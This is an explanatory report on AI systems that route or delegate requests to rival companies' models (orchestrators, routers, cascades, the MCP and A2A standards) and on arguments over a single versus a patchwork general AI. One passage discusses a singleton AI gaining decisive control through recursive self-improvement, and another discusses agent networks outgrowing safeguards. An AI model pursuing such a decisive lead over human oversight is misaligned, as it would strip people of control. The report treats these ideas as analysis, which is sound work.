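# AI systems that delegate to other companies' models, and the idea of a single general AI

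## How a request travels through several companies' models

Some AI systems answer a request by passing all or part of it to models that other companies built, including companies that compete with each other. A *model* here is a trained neural network that a company offers through an interface or as downloadable weights, the numbers that training produces. Examples are OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi. The user of such a system types into one box, reads one answer, and may never learn that three or four companies' models helped produce it.

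Two kinds of program pass requests to other models. A *router* picks one model for each request or step, usually before seeing any answer. An *orchestrator* is itself a model that splits a task, assigns the parts to other models and combines the results. Both fit poorly with the common expectation that one laboratory will build one system with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to do the full range of mental tasks people can do. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues point out in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that most AI safety research has assumed AGI will take this form.

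### One request, step by step

Suppose someone asks an assistant for a short report on the European heat pump market, with current sales figures, a chart, and a small program that redraws the chart when new figures come out. The example is invented, but its steps mostly follow a working design that *Uno-Orchestra* (Cui, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes in full. The orchestrator, the model that directs the others, is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, meaning that anyone can download and run it. It has seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Its *model pool*, the set of models it may choose from, holds nine commercial models from Google, Moonshot, OpenAI and Anthropic, so, counting Alibaba's, models from five companies can work on one answer.

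The request arrives at a user interface, perhaps a chat window or a phone app. The software behind it stores the conversation and the user's permissions, and passes the text to the orchestrator.

The orchestrator can now answer directly or delegate. It can say what year the euro came into use without calling an outside model. For the report, it writes a plan: find the latest sales figures, extract the numbers from the documents, write the plotting program, run it to make the chart, and write the text. The plan also records which steps depend on others. The chart requires the sales figures, but a model can write the plotting program using dummy numbers, so the search and the programming can happen at the same time. Tomašev and colleagues use a similar job, a financial analysis, to illustrate this division of labour among *agents* (models set up to take actions over several steps). One agent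 searches for news and company filings, another extracts revenue and income from them, a third runs code to find trends, and the orchestrator writes the summary.

Each part then needs a *worker*, a model that receives a part of the task from an orchestrator. Uno-Orchestra chooses both a model and a type of action, such as reasoning step by step, reading a document, searching or running code. The designers rule out some combinations because not every model can perform every action. Prices per token (a word or a piece of one) vary more than a hundredfold across the pool, so a simple lookup should not go to the most expensive model.

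Cui and colleagues used the training reward to teach the orchestrator to keep costs low. A correct final answer earned between 0.9 and 1 point, with more for cheaper delegation. A wrong answer earned at most 0.1, however cheap it was. They also replaced the workers' names with numbered labels and reshuffled the labels for every training episode, so the orchestrator could not rely on a brand's reputation and had to learn from the replies what each worker was good at.

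A router sends on the whole request without writing a plan. In *ScoutRoute*, Bharucha and Pandhare (2026) built a router that runs each request once through a cheap "scout" model and feeds the scout's internal numbers to five simple classifiers. Each classifier estimates the chance that one of five candidate models would answer correctly. Mathematics and programming questions go to the specialist for that subject unless another candidate's estimate is higher by a set margin. Only the chosen candidate then runs.

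A *cascade* sends a request to a cheap model first, then passes it to a stronger one if the answer looks poor. The quality and cost of the system depend on how it tests the first answer. A lax test lets bad answers through, while a strict one means paying for two models on nearly every request. Moslem and Kelleher (2026) found in their survey, *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, that working products often combine routers with cascades.

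A worker sees only the part of the conversation that the orchestrator sends it. Under the Model Context Protocol, a widely used design for connecting models to outside programs, the full conversation stays with the user's application, and each outside service receives only the context it needs. For the heat pump report, the searching worker might see a single instruction to find unit sales in Germany, France and Italy for the latest quarter, with sources. This protects the customer by withholding their name and purpose, which the worker's maker doesn't need to know. But the orchestrator may also leave out something the worker needs. If the customer mentioned three messages earlier that only air-to-water units matter, and the orchestrator omits this, the worker will return accurate figures for the wrong product.

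The orchestrator receives the replies as text and reads them together with its own plan. It can then send part of the request out again, change the plan or write the final answer. Cui and colleagues allowed it at most eight turns during the reinforcement-learning stage of its training.

The orchestrator can check some kinds of work better than others. Programs are easy to check because the system can run them in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and return the real output or the error message. Moslem and Kelleher describe a cascade for programming in which each model writes tests along with its code, and the request moves to a larger model if the best attempt does poorly on those tests. Sales figures can't be tested this way. The orchestrator can ask for the source or send a second worker to look, but if both workers read the same mistaken press release, they will give the same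 wrong figure.

Asking workers how sure they are may not help either. In *LDP* (Prakash, 2026), a system combined three models' opinions on 15 tasks, and its answers were worse when the opinions came with unreliable confidence scores than when they came with none. The study is weak evidence because it used so few tasks and small models running on one desktop machine, but it suggests that an orchestrator should not treat a worker's stated confidence as a check.

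Finally, the orchestrator writes the report, places the chart and attaches the program, so the customer reads a single text in a consistent voice. One leading model with a search tool and a place to run code could have produced the same report on its own, so using several models is justified only if it costs less or improves quality.

### Tool calls and the two shared standards

A language model only produces text. To use a calculator, it writes a *tool call*, a structured request that names an outside program and gives the input values. Software around the model recognises the format, runs the calculator and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then continues writing. A search engine works the same way, taking a query and returning a page of results.

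A model can call another company's model in the same way it calls any other tool. For example, a developer can set up a tool called "ask_coder" that takes one input, a description of a programming task. A few lines of code forward that input to a rival's model and return the reply. The calling model receives the tool's name, a description of the tool and the text it returns, as it would with a calculator tool.

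The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, makes this pattern a public standard. A service lists its tools, each with a name, a schema that defines the inputs it accepts, and usually a description in ordinary language. The application fetches the list, the model picks a tool, and the application sends the call. The result may be text, an image, sound or structured data. If a call fails, for instance because a date is in the wrong format, the service returns an error message that the model can use to correct the call and try again. The specification recommends but does not require that a person always be able to refuse a call and that applications validate results before passing them to the model.

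The current version dates from 28 July 2026. Its main change is that every request now carries all the information needed to handle it, so any copy of a service can answer without a record of earlier requests. A tool that has to link several calls, such as a shopping basket, returns an identifier, which the model passes back with the next call. The Model Context Protocol team (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month for its main software kits. That figure is a poor measure of how many people use MCP, because automated systems fetch the same packages repeatedly, but developers have clearly adopted it on a large scale.

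A calculator and a rival company's model may share a format but behave differently. The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* distinguishes tools, which take well-defined inputs and behave predictably, from agents, which plan, hold longer exchanges and are harder to predict. Its example is a car repair shop run by AI agents. When a customer reports a rattling noise and the shop manager asks for a video, that is a conversation between agents, as is the mechanic's question to a parts supplier. The mechanic's use of a diagnostic scanner is a tool call. The distinction is not strict, since an agent with a narrow, well-defined skill can also offer that skill as a tool.

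A second standard, Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, covers the conversations between agents. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes it through four objects. An Agent Card is a public file that describes what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. A Task is the unit of work, with a number and a state such as working, completed, failed or waiting for input. Messages carry text, files or data between the two sides, and an Artifact is the finished product. For the heat pump report, an orchestrator could read the card of a market research firm's agent, open a task, answer a question about which countries to cover, and collect a table of sales at the end. According to Ghumare, the caller cannot see the other agent's tools, memory, plan or model.

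According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organisations support A2A, including direct competitors, and the founding group included Amazon's cloud business, Google and Microsoft. The foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation, has hosted both standards since August 2026.

Neither MCP nor A2A chooses which agent handles a request. Prakash distinguishes these protocols, which govern how agents communicate, from routers, which select an agent. He objects that the protocols give a router names, descriptions and lists of skills, but have no standard place for a model's identity, measured quality or price. Prakash designed a protocol that supplies this information and tested it on 30 tasks with three small models. The answers averaged 6.8 out of 10, compared with 7.4 when the system matched tasks to skill names alone, a difference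 well within chance. The test gives no evidence that supplying the information improves answers, though it may matter more with a larger pool of models.

### Three different things that people call routing

Some routing stays within one company's system. For example, OpenAI built a router into GPT-5 that chose among OpenAI's own models. In such a product, one company trains every model, sets every price, and can adjust the models and the router to suit each other.

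Some AI systems send requests to models made by several companies. Commercial examples include Perplexity Computer, an agent product, and Sakana AI's Fugu, a model trained to direct other models. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a pool of 13 leading models from eight providers for testing. The company that runs the router or orchestrator is an *intermediary* between the user and the model makers. It rents access to their models and cannot retrain the closed ones. A supplier can change its model, raise the price or stop selling.

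The third arrangement, "mixture of experts", sounds like the second and has almost nothing to do with it. Here the experts are parts of a single network, and a small component called a gate selects a few of them for each token at each layer. The layer's output is a weighted sum:

y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x)

In this formula, x is the list of numbers that represents the token, Eᵢ(x) is what expert i computes from it, and gᵢ(x) is the weight the gate assigns to that expert. The sum includes only the selected experts. A layer typically has between 8 and 128 experts, and only 2 to 15% of the network's parameters may be active for a given input, which keeps a very large network affordable to run.

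Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, found that each expert in two open-weight networks handles a mix of mostly unrelated material, rather than one subject such as medicine or law, as the name suggests. For each expert, they took the 20 features of the text that best predicted its selection and grouped them by meaning. A subject specialist's features would all fall into one group. The experts' features fell into about 11 groups on average, compared with between 16 and 17 under random assignment, which indicates a little thematic order.

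An expert in a mixture-of-experts network only computes intermediate numbers, so it cannot answer a question or take delegated work on its own. Bharucha and Pandhare note that developers train the gate together with its experts, so they cannot reuse the gate to choose among models that different companies trained separately. For this report's purposes, a mixture-of-experts network counts as one model, and it can be one of the models in another company's pool.

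### Early systems

The main ideas come from systems introduced in 2023 and 2024 that are no longer current. In early 2023 researchers at Meta presented Toolformer, a language model that learned to insert calls to a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools into its own text. HuggingGPT, an early orchestrator in the sense used here, followed within weeks. It used ChatGPT to plan a task, pick specialised models from Hugging Face's public collection by their descriptions, and write up the results. FrugalGPT, from Stanford, was a cascade that tried models from small to large and used a trained scorer to decide when an answer was good enough. RouteLLM, in 2024, addressed the simplest routing problem, choosing between one strong, expensive model and one weak, cheap one. Its developers trained the router largely on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers. For each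 request, the router estimated how likely the strong model was to win such a comparison.

Those early projects treated delegation mainly as a way to save money or add a missing skill. The heat pump report raises the larger problem of identifying the general intelligence in a system that answers well because it uses rival companies' models. The orchestrator in the example is a small model that depends on its workers for the harder parts, and a worker that receives only its own instruction has no information about the report's purpose. Tomašev and colleagues would credit the ability to the group, since in their version of the example no single agent can do the financial analysis. But the group exists only as long as the companies behind it keep selling to the intermediary.

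## What "a single general AI" can mean, and the arguments for one or many

People who expect one laboratory to build one general AI may mean that one model will do every task best, that one laboratory will build everything a general system needs, that one system will gain a decisive lead over all others, or only that users will deal with one assistant. Any of these claims could be true while the rest are false. A system that mixes rival companies' models is evidence against some of these claims and has no bearing on others.

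### Four claims in one phrase

The claim that one model will do every task best concerns only quality, so a cheaper or faster model that answers equally well does not count against it. The claim would gain support if one model led clearly in every field, and lose support if a specialist or a rival kept a clear lead in some field through several rounds of releases. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, that no single model leads on every benchmark. This is weak evidence against the claim, because the leaders are mostly the same few general-purpose models from the largest laboratories, and a narrow lead may not outlast the next release.

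A laboratory could build everything a general system needs without having one model that is best at everything. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #134* (September 2025) reports two examples from OpenAI. The company released a version of GPT-5 specialised for programming, which scored 51.3% on tasks that involve reorganising existing code, against 33.9% for the ordinary GPT-5. It also entered a group of its own models under the rules of that year's International Collegiate Programming Contest. GPT-5 and an experimental model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit. The group solved all 12 problems, one more than the best human team, and the experimental model solved the hardest. Both examples count against the idea that one model is best at everything, but they are compatible with a laboratory that needs no outside models. Refuting that self-sufficiency would require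 showing that a laboratory's best system improves noticeably, at the same cost, when it can also call on rivals' models.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency could be a government or an AI. An AI might reach that position by getting so far ahead that nobody could resist it. In such scenarios, this usually happens through recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research and the resulting better AI speeds it up further. How far the leader pulls ahead depends largely on how capability grows. If capability x grows in proportion to itself, dx/dt = kx, growth is exponential, and the ratio between a leader and a follower with the same k stays fixed. If better AI also raises the growth rate, as in dx/dt = kx², growth is hyperbolic, and a small initial lead becomes enormous within a finite time.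 In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider hyperbolic growth possible but note that physical systems usually reach limits long before the curve becomes vertical.

A widening gap between the leading laboratory and the rest would support the singleton claim, and rivals reaching the same results at nearly the same time would weaken it. Genewein and colleagues cite AI-produced refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are, from both OpenAI and Anthropic. One shared result is a poor measure of the overall gap, but rivals would rarely match the results of a laboratory far ahead of them. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, expects many competing AIs, arguing that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, that hardware is hard to scale, and that the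 margins between competitors are narrow.

Whether users will deal with one assistant is a question about products, and the relevant evidence is how many AI services people use and whether one of them handles most of the work. Mowshowitz quotes a comparison of office tools in which Olivia Moore and Daisy Zhao found that the market had split into general assistants, which were flexible but less polished, and specialised products for jobs such as email, slides and notes. Even if one assistant replaced all of these, many companies could still be behind it, as in the heat pump report example. The claim that users will deal with one assistant matters mainly for business, because the company that owns the assistant controls the relationship with the customer.

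### The case for many

*Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), by Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, was the best-known early case against a single AI agent. Drexler objected that researchers had modelled advanced AI on an idealised human decision-maker with goals of its own. He proposed starting from the research and development that AI developers do and the tasks that their products, which he called services, perform for people. Research and development also consists of tasks, so developers can automate more and more of it, and each improvement makes the next service easier to build. Drexler called the end point Comprehensive AI Services, a collection of services that covers practically everything people want done.

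In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, slides for a January 2019 workshop, Drexler (2019) wrote that the "C" (comprehensive) in CAIS takes the place of the "G" (general) in AGI. No single service has to be general, because generality lies in the ability to develop new services as people need them. Scott Alexander's *Book Review: Reframing Superintelligence* gives the example of a future Google Translate that handles hundreds of languages and multilingual puns better than any human translator. It would still be a translation app, without the goal of taking over the world or even of improving. According to Shah's (2019) summary, *Reframing Superintelligence*, such services could together surpass human abilities before anyone builds a single general agent.

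Events since 2019 have only partly supported this picture. Drexler's examples suggested separate products for separate tasks, but a single language model now translates, programs and answers medical questions. But companies mostly sell these general models for bounded jobs, and tool calls let one product use another as a service. An owner who wants an AI to make money by whatever means it can find needs an agent with an open-ended goal, which a catalogue of bounded services does not supply. Drexler allowed for agents, but as one class of product among others. His argument also does not require more than one laboratory, since one company could own the whole catalogue.

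In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues put the case for many AIs in economic terms. Their patchwork AGI hypothesis is that general ability may first arise from many agents working together, none of which is general alone. Agents would pass each task to whichever one had the right skill or tools, and would split tasks that no single agent could handle. The result would be a mature economy of agents in which people mainly direct and check the work, more what the paper calls a "state of affairs" than a machine.

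The first economic argument for many agents is that a leading model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper models that are good enough, and their demand supports a wide range of specialised agents. Tomašev and colleagues add that specialists may keep a small price advantage even if leading models become much cheaper. That advantage matters less as prices fall. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload is falling at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. A person asking one question would then save too little to justify choosing a specialist, though a company sending billions of requests would still notice the saving. The newest and most capable models may also stay expensive, which would still be a reason to use them sparingly.

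Falling prices could also help intermediaries. Genewein and colleagues expect cheap, widely available AI to make suppliers interchangeable for the kinds of work that today's models can do, as happened with many manufactured goods. Buyers who can switch suppliers have little reason to depend on one laboratory.

Tomašev and colleagues also appeal to dispersed knowledge, as Friedrich Hayek did in defending markets. The facts needed to run an economy are scattered among millions of people, and no central planner can collect them all. Similarly, an AI laboratory has not seen a hospital's patient records or a manufacturer's list of unreliable suppliers. But this only shows that local knowledge has to reach the AI somehow. One laboratory's model could run in every hospital, with each hospital supplying its own records. The argument supports many different models only if local knowledge works much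 better when a developer trains it into a specialised model than when a user puts it in the request.

Their example of agents that share the work on a financial report has a similar gap, because the agents differ mostly in the tools they have. One capable model with all the tools could probably write the report, just as one leading model could have handled the heat pump report. The example supports patchwork AGI only if something prevents a single agent from having every tool, such as security rules, licences or a limit on how much text a model can take in at once.

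The hypothesis also assumes that no individual model comes close to general ability. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues cited measurements showing that most models failed on software tasks that take people longer than three hours. A year later, the best models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. As individual models become more capable, it becomes less likely that a group will become general before any of its members does.

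Tomašev and colleagues expect the pace to depend on how hard it is to connect agents. The network stays sparse if every connection needs custom software and a contract. Standards such as MCP and A2A could remove most of that work and expense, and the network could then grow quickly, perhaps faster than people can develop safeguards. General ability might build up gradually or appear suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator. It might also emerge without a central orchestrator, since agents could buy skills from each other.

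A patchwork AGI could therefore arrive without anybody announcing it. Tomašev and colleagues propose a test for recognising one. The group must routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, across enough kinds of mental work to count as general. To apply the test, they suggest tracking the hardest tasks the best groups can complete and how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities, and looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

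A mixed system fails the test if its best member could have done the job alone, even if the system does it more cheaply or slightly better. The test also excludes any group with a member that is already an AGI. A weaker sense of patchwork AGI allows people to take part, but only if the agents set the objectives and hire people for narrow or physical tasks. Without that condition, almost any company that uses AI would qualify.

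### A mathematical argument for dividing the work

Tomašev and colleagues argue that dividing the work would be economical. Liao and colleagues try to prove that it would also produce better answers. They imagine K kinds of task, where task k makes up a share αₖ of the work. A developer who trains a single model must find one setting of its weights, θ, that keeps the average error over all tasks as low as possible. A specialist needs only the setting that suits its own task, θₖ*. If these settings differ, the single model's error L is approximately:

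L(θ) ≈ Σ αₖ Lₖ(θₖ*) + ½ Σ αₖ ‖θ − θₖ*‖²ₖ

The first sum is the error of a team of perfect specialists. The second is the error added by compromising on one shared setting. It grows with the distance between that setting and each specialist's, and gives that distance more weight where small changes do more damage. Liao and colleagues call this added error the Average Trap.

For example, suppose a model has one adjustable number, and the best value is 0 for one task and 2 for another. If error is the squared distance from the best value and both tasks are equally common, a single model has the lowest average error at 1, where its error on each task is 1. Two specialists, set to 0 and 2, would have zero error.

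The argument is weaker if the toy model has two adjustable numbers and its input identifies the task, because it can then use 0 for one task and 2 for the other without compromising. A language model's input does identify the task, through the user's request. The proof also assumes that each task has an isolated best setting, but large networks usually have many settings that fit their training data about equally well, and some of these may suit several tasks at once. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that real networks are more complicated than their assumption, but reply that compromise still hurts performance as long as the tasks pull the weights in conflicting directions. The proof cannot show how strongly tasks conflict in a leading model, which would have to be measured.

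The second step of the argument concerns training data. Let D be the number of dimensions needed to describe all the tasks together and d the number needed for the hardest single task, with d much smaller than D. With N training examples, and leaving out constants, the errors shrink as follows:

single model: N^(−1/D)
K specialists with a perfect router: K · N^(−1/d)

For example, with D = 20, d = 4, ten specialists and 10,000 training examples, the error figure is 0.63 for the single model and 1.0 for the specialists, so the single model does better. With 100 million examples, the figures are 0.40 and 0.10, so the specialists do much better. Liao and colleagues describe the advantage as exponential. More precisely, the number of examples a single model needs to reach a given error grows exponentially with D.

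This comparison favours the specialists because the designer specifies where each task lies for the routed system. It also assumes that the single model learns the whole space without ever learning that the data fall into simpler groups, although finding such patterns is much of what neural networks do in training.

The main result also assumes that someone has divided the tasks perfectly, that the tasks share no underlying structure and that the router makes no mistakes. Liao and colleagues relax the second assumption in an appendix, where γ is the share of structure the tasks have in common. The loss from compromise shrinks to (1 − γ) times its full size. Reading a contract and reading a medical report both depend on understanding language, so γ may be high for much office work, but the paper gives no estimate.

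Routing errors complicate the result further, because a router makes more mistakes when it has more specialists to choose from, and each mistake does more harm when the specialists have less in common. Liao and colleagues conclude that there is an ideal number of specialists, since too few give too little specialisation and too many cause too many routing errors. Their formula does not fully support this conclusion. The term that should represent the benefit of specialisation is proportional to K, so it rises as specialists are added unless each task also becomes simpler. Tasks may well become simpler in practice, but the formula does not include this effect.

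Liao and colleagues then extend the analysis from a router to a network of agents that pass work to each other. The chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step, so ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time all succeed only about 60% of the time. They therefore recommend checks after long chains of work and before important decisions. They attribute the frequent failures of existing multi-agent systems to poor design. This is plausible, but it makes the thesis hard to test, because a defender can blame any failure on the design.

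The proof applies poorly to the systems in this report because most of their worker models are not specialists. Uno-Orchestra's pool, for example, consists mainly of general-purpose products. If the Average Trap is real, it affects each of these models. A mixed pool could still do better than its best member if rival laboratories had made different compromises in their models, but only tests can show whether they have.

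### The case for one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made a brief argument for a single agent. Responding to a post about a research agent, a single trained model that had outperformed more complicated multi-agent systems, he wrote that "In the limit, there is zero alpha for multiple agents over one agent". Investors use "alpha" for a return above that of the market, so he meant that a team has no advantage over one sufficiently capable agent. In his view, ordinary training can find a better way to divide the work inside a single model than developers can by designing a team by hand. He added one exception, that a team with more computing power can beat a more efficient single agent that has less.

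His argument relies on the "bitter lesson", from a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton described how researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision made quick progress by building their own knowledge into programs, then lost to general methods that used more computing power for search and learning. A hand-built team of agents looks like another case of built-in human knowledge. So does a specialised model for law or medicine, if the next general model absorbs its skills and improves at everything else.

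The theory of universal intelligence gives this view a formal counterpart. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined the intelligence of an agent π as its average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on simpler ones:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here μ is a task, V(π, μ) is how well the agent does on it, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the task. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI has the highest possible score. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, explain that a specialised program may beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, but that AIXI eventually wins as the set grows broader, provided it has the same training data. The theory therefore supports Yudkowsky's claim in the limit, but no computer can run AIXI, because it would need unlimited computation.

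Another argument for a single general AI is that AI systems have less need than people to specialise and trade. A lawyer can't copy a chemist's knowledge and has too little time to learn both professions, so people specialise, and they need prices, contracts and managers to work together. Genewein and colleagues note that operators can copy an AI exactly, including everything it has learned, and that identical copies can pool the changes each makes to its weights during training. A skill that one copy learns could soon spread to all of them. On this view, copies of one system would have little reason to trade with each other, and people who predict a market of specialised AIs are wrongly assuming that AIs share human limits.

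### Limits of computing power, context and ownership

Mowshowitz replied in the same newsletter that Yudkowsky's claim, like many others, is true at the limit but false in practice. But he agreed with part of the argument, because he thinks a more unified system becomes preferable as agents get better relative to the task. In his view, the reasons to use several agents are that they can work at the same time and that a specialist may be better or more efficient than a generalist.

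Neither reason requires more than one company. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* describes products that run several copies of one company's model. In Grok 4 Heavy and o3-pro, every copy works on the same problem, while Anthropic's research tool gives each copy a different part. Epoch AI finds that using several agents improves results greatly only on tasks that can be split into parts needing little shared context. It believes most economically relevant tasks are like this, but considers the exact share an open question.

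A single agent is limited by how much text its model can take in at once, and filling that space with everything about a long project is slow and expensive. An orchestrator can give each worker only the relevant part. The same limit affects the argument from copying, because a copy that has read one company's files for a month knows things that the others do not, and sharing all of that with every copy would soon fill the space available. Developers might eventually train new knowledge into the weights as it arrives, but they would still have to prevent it from displacing older knowledge. Copies of one model that have worked for different customers may therefore come to differ.

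A reader's comment under *AI #134* suggests that a sufficiently powerful model could simulate a discussion among several agents, or contain several agents within its own network. The developer would count such a system as one model, while someone studying how it reasons would count many agents. Yudkowsky could accept this, since he objects to a division of labour that people design by hand.

The arguments for a single general AI are much weaker when the models belong to different companies. A model's operator can copy it freely, but OpenAI cannot copy Claude, because Anthropic owns the weights. Even with the weights, OpenAI could not simply merge two differently built networks. Identical copies can pool what they learn, while models from different companies normally exchange text through paid interfaces. Companies still need prices and contracts to use each other's models because they are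 separate owners.

A laboratory could instead train its own model until it matched the rival's skill, which would take time and suitable data that may be private. If each laboratory needs six months to match a rival's latest improvement, and improvements keep coming, no particular advantage lasts. At most moments, though, some rival is better at something, so an intermediary that can buy from everyone may stay slightly ahead. If catching up takes two weeks, that advantage is hardly worth the trouble of maintaining a mixed system. The limit argument does not establish which case is more realistic.

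Genewein and colleagues leave the outcome open. They describe one future in which huge collectives of nearly identical AIs share everything they learn, and another in which very different specialists and generalists organise themselves through something like a market. They also note that a single superintelligence might consist of millions of running copies. An engineer managing the machines would count such a collective as many AIs, but a customer asking who made them would count it as one.

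### Is an orchestrator that borrows skills itself general?

Whether a mixed system counts as a general AI depends on the definition. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed one, defining AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, the paper uses a widely used theory of human intelligence to divide general ability into ten parts, each worth 10% of the score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. In October 2025, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with both getting zero for storing long-term memories.

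Other definitions consider only results, which makes it easier for a system with hired help to qualify.

| Definition of AGI or intelligence | Would an orchestrator with outside workers qualify? |
|---|---|
| Performs any task that people can routinely perform (Tomašev and colleagues) | Yes, if the whole system performs them |
| About as capable as the median person on most mental tasks (Genewein and colleagues) | Yes, if the whole system counts as the AI |
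| Average performance over all computable tasks (Legg and Hutter) | The whole system gets a score, but there is no pass mark |
| Versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult in ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Doubtful where a worker hides an ability that the orchestrator lacks |
| Can generate $100 billion in profit (reported view of OpenAI and Microsoft) | Yes, if it earned enough |

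Hendrycks and colleagues reject the profit test, because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent. They also warn against "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to compensate for a weakness. A model that cannot form long-term memories may reread a huge amount of text for every request, and one that recalls facts unreliably may look them up with a search engine. The answers improve, but search does not give the model a lasting memory of its own experience. People who see only the answers may think AGI is closer than it is.

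By extension, a model that sends every picture to a rival's model has not gained the ability to see. But Hendrycks and colleagues do not require an AI to be a single network. They suggest that long-term memory might come from an added module that keeps adjusting a model's weights. They also tested GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode, in which OpenAI's software decides how to handle each question, and gave the system a single score. If a system of parts from one company can count as one AI, then having several parts cannot disqualify an orchestrator. Anyone who objects has to argue that the borrowed part does not really supply the missing ability, or that it belongs to someone else.

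An AI system that delegates to other models can be compared to a person who uses software or to a firm that employs people. An accountant with a spreadsheet chooses the formulas, understands the results and could do the sums by hand, only more slowly. Most people would credit the accountant with the skill. The director of a firm may know nothing about accounting, but the firm can produce its accounts because it employs someone who does, so the skill belongs to the firm. Tomašev and colleagues also compare groups of AI agents to corporations, which can do things that no employee could do alone.

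An orchestrator that calls a calculator resembles the accountant, and one that hands a hard programming job to a rival company's stronger model resembles the director. Directing also takes skill, because the orchestrator has to understand the request, divide it sensibly, choose workers and notice bad work. Hendrycks and colleagues' tests of reasoning include planning and learning an unstated rule from feedback, so an orchestrator would earn some of its score through its own abilities, though it would get no credit for a worker's knowledge of chemistry.

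The comparison with a firm is imperfect. Employees usually stay for years, learn the business and work for one employer. A worker model may receive a single instruction, keep no memory of it and serve the intermediary's competitors at the same time. The group that wrote the heat pump report is therefore more like the subcontractors on a building site than the staff of a company. The stable clusters that Tomašev and colleagues would look for would be more like a firm.

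Genewein and colleagues face a related problem in defining superintelligence by comparison with people. People with better tools can do more, and in principle they could pass any test by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer. The definition therefore limits the tools, requiring a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. Genewein and colleagues also consider a stricter definition, under which a system is superintelligent if adding a large group of people to it makes practically no difference to its performance.

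Evaluators could treat orchestrators in the same way. They could test the orchestrator alone, the orchestrator with its workers, and the best worker alone with the same tools. If the orchestrator scores almost as well without its workers, the generality is its own. If its score drops sharply without them and the best worker does as well as the whole system, the generality is in that worker, and the orchestrator adds only convenience or a lower price. The patchwork hypothesis applies to the remaining case, in which the whole system can do a broad range of tasks that neither the orchestrator nor any worker can do alone.

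Borrowed skills also differ in how easily the borrower can lose them. An orchestrator can keep using open-weight worker models that its owner has downloaded and runs on its own machines, even if their maker closes. If it rents closed models, it loses their skills when the supplier stops selling access. By any definition of generality based on results, the orchestrator then becomes less general, even though its own weights haven't changed.

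## Tests of routers: how much is gained by choosing a model for each request

Combining rival laboratories' models improves answers only if the models fail on different questions and the system can tell which one to use. Routers offer the simplest test of both conditions because a router only decides which model gets each request. Researchers give every model in the pool the same questions and record which answers are correct. They can then calculate any router's score by looking up its choices in that record.

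### The most a router can gain

Suppose a test has N questions, and let y(i, m) be 1 if model m answers question i correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The *best single model* is the model in the pool with the highest average score, used for every request. The *oracle* is an imaginary router that always picks a model that answers correctly, if the pool has one. If r(i) is the model that a real router picks for question i, the three accuracies are:

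best single model: A_best = maxₘ (1/N) Σᵢ y(i, m)
real router: A_router = (1/N) Σᵢ y(i, r(i))
oracle: A_oracle = (1/N) Σᵢ maxₘ y(i, m)

The best single model's score, A_best, is the highest average that any one model achieves across all the questions. The oracle's score, A_oracle, is the average of the best result on each question. The most a router can gain over the best single model is A_oracle − A_best. The *oracle gap*, A_oracle − A_router, is how far a real router's average score falls below the oracle's.

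For example, suppose that on a test of 100 questions, model A gets 80 right, model B gets 70 right, and 60 of those are questions they both get right. Then A alone gets 20 right, B alone gets 10 right, and neither gets the last 10. The oracle scores 60 + 20 + 10 = 90, so a router can gain at most 10 points over always using A.

A real router will gain less, because it will sometimes switch to B on a question that only A can answer. Suppose it chooses correctly 70% of the time, both on the 10 questions that need B and on the 20 that need A. It gains 7 questions and loses 6, for a score of 81. At two thirds, the gains and losses cancel out, and below that the router does worse than A alone. Always using A is already the right choice on two thirds of these 30 questions, so a router that learns only that A is the better model gains nothing.

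### What a cheap first attempt saves

A system that chooses among models can also save money without improving the answers. Suppose a cheap model costs 1 unit per request and a strong one costs 10, and a cascade always tries the cheap model first. If the cheap model can handle 60% of requests, the other 40% then go to the strong model. The average cost is 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 5 units, instead of 10.

More generally, if the cheap model costs c, the strong model costs C, and the cheap model settles a share s of the requests, the average cost is c + (1 − s)C. This is less than C whenever s is greater than c/C. In the example, the cascade breaks even when the cheap model settles 10% of requests.

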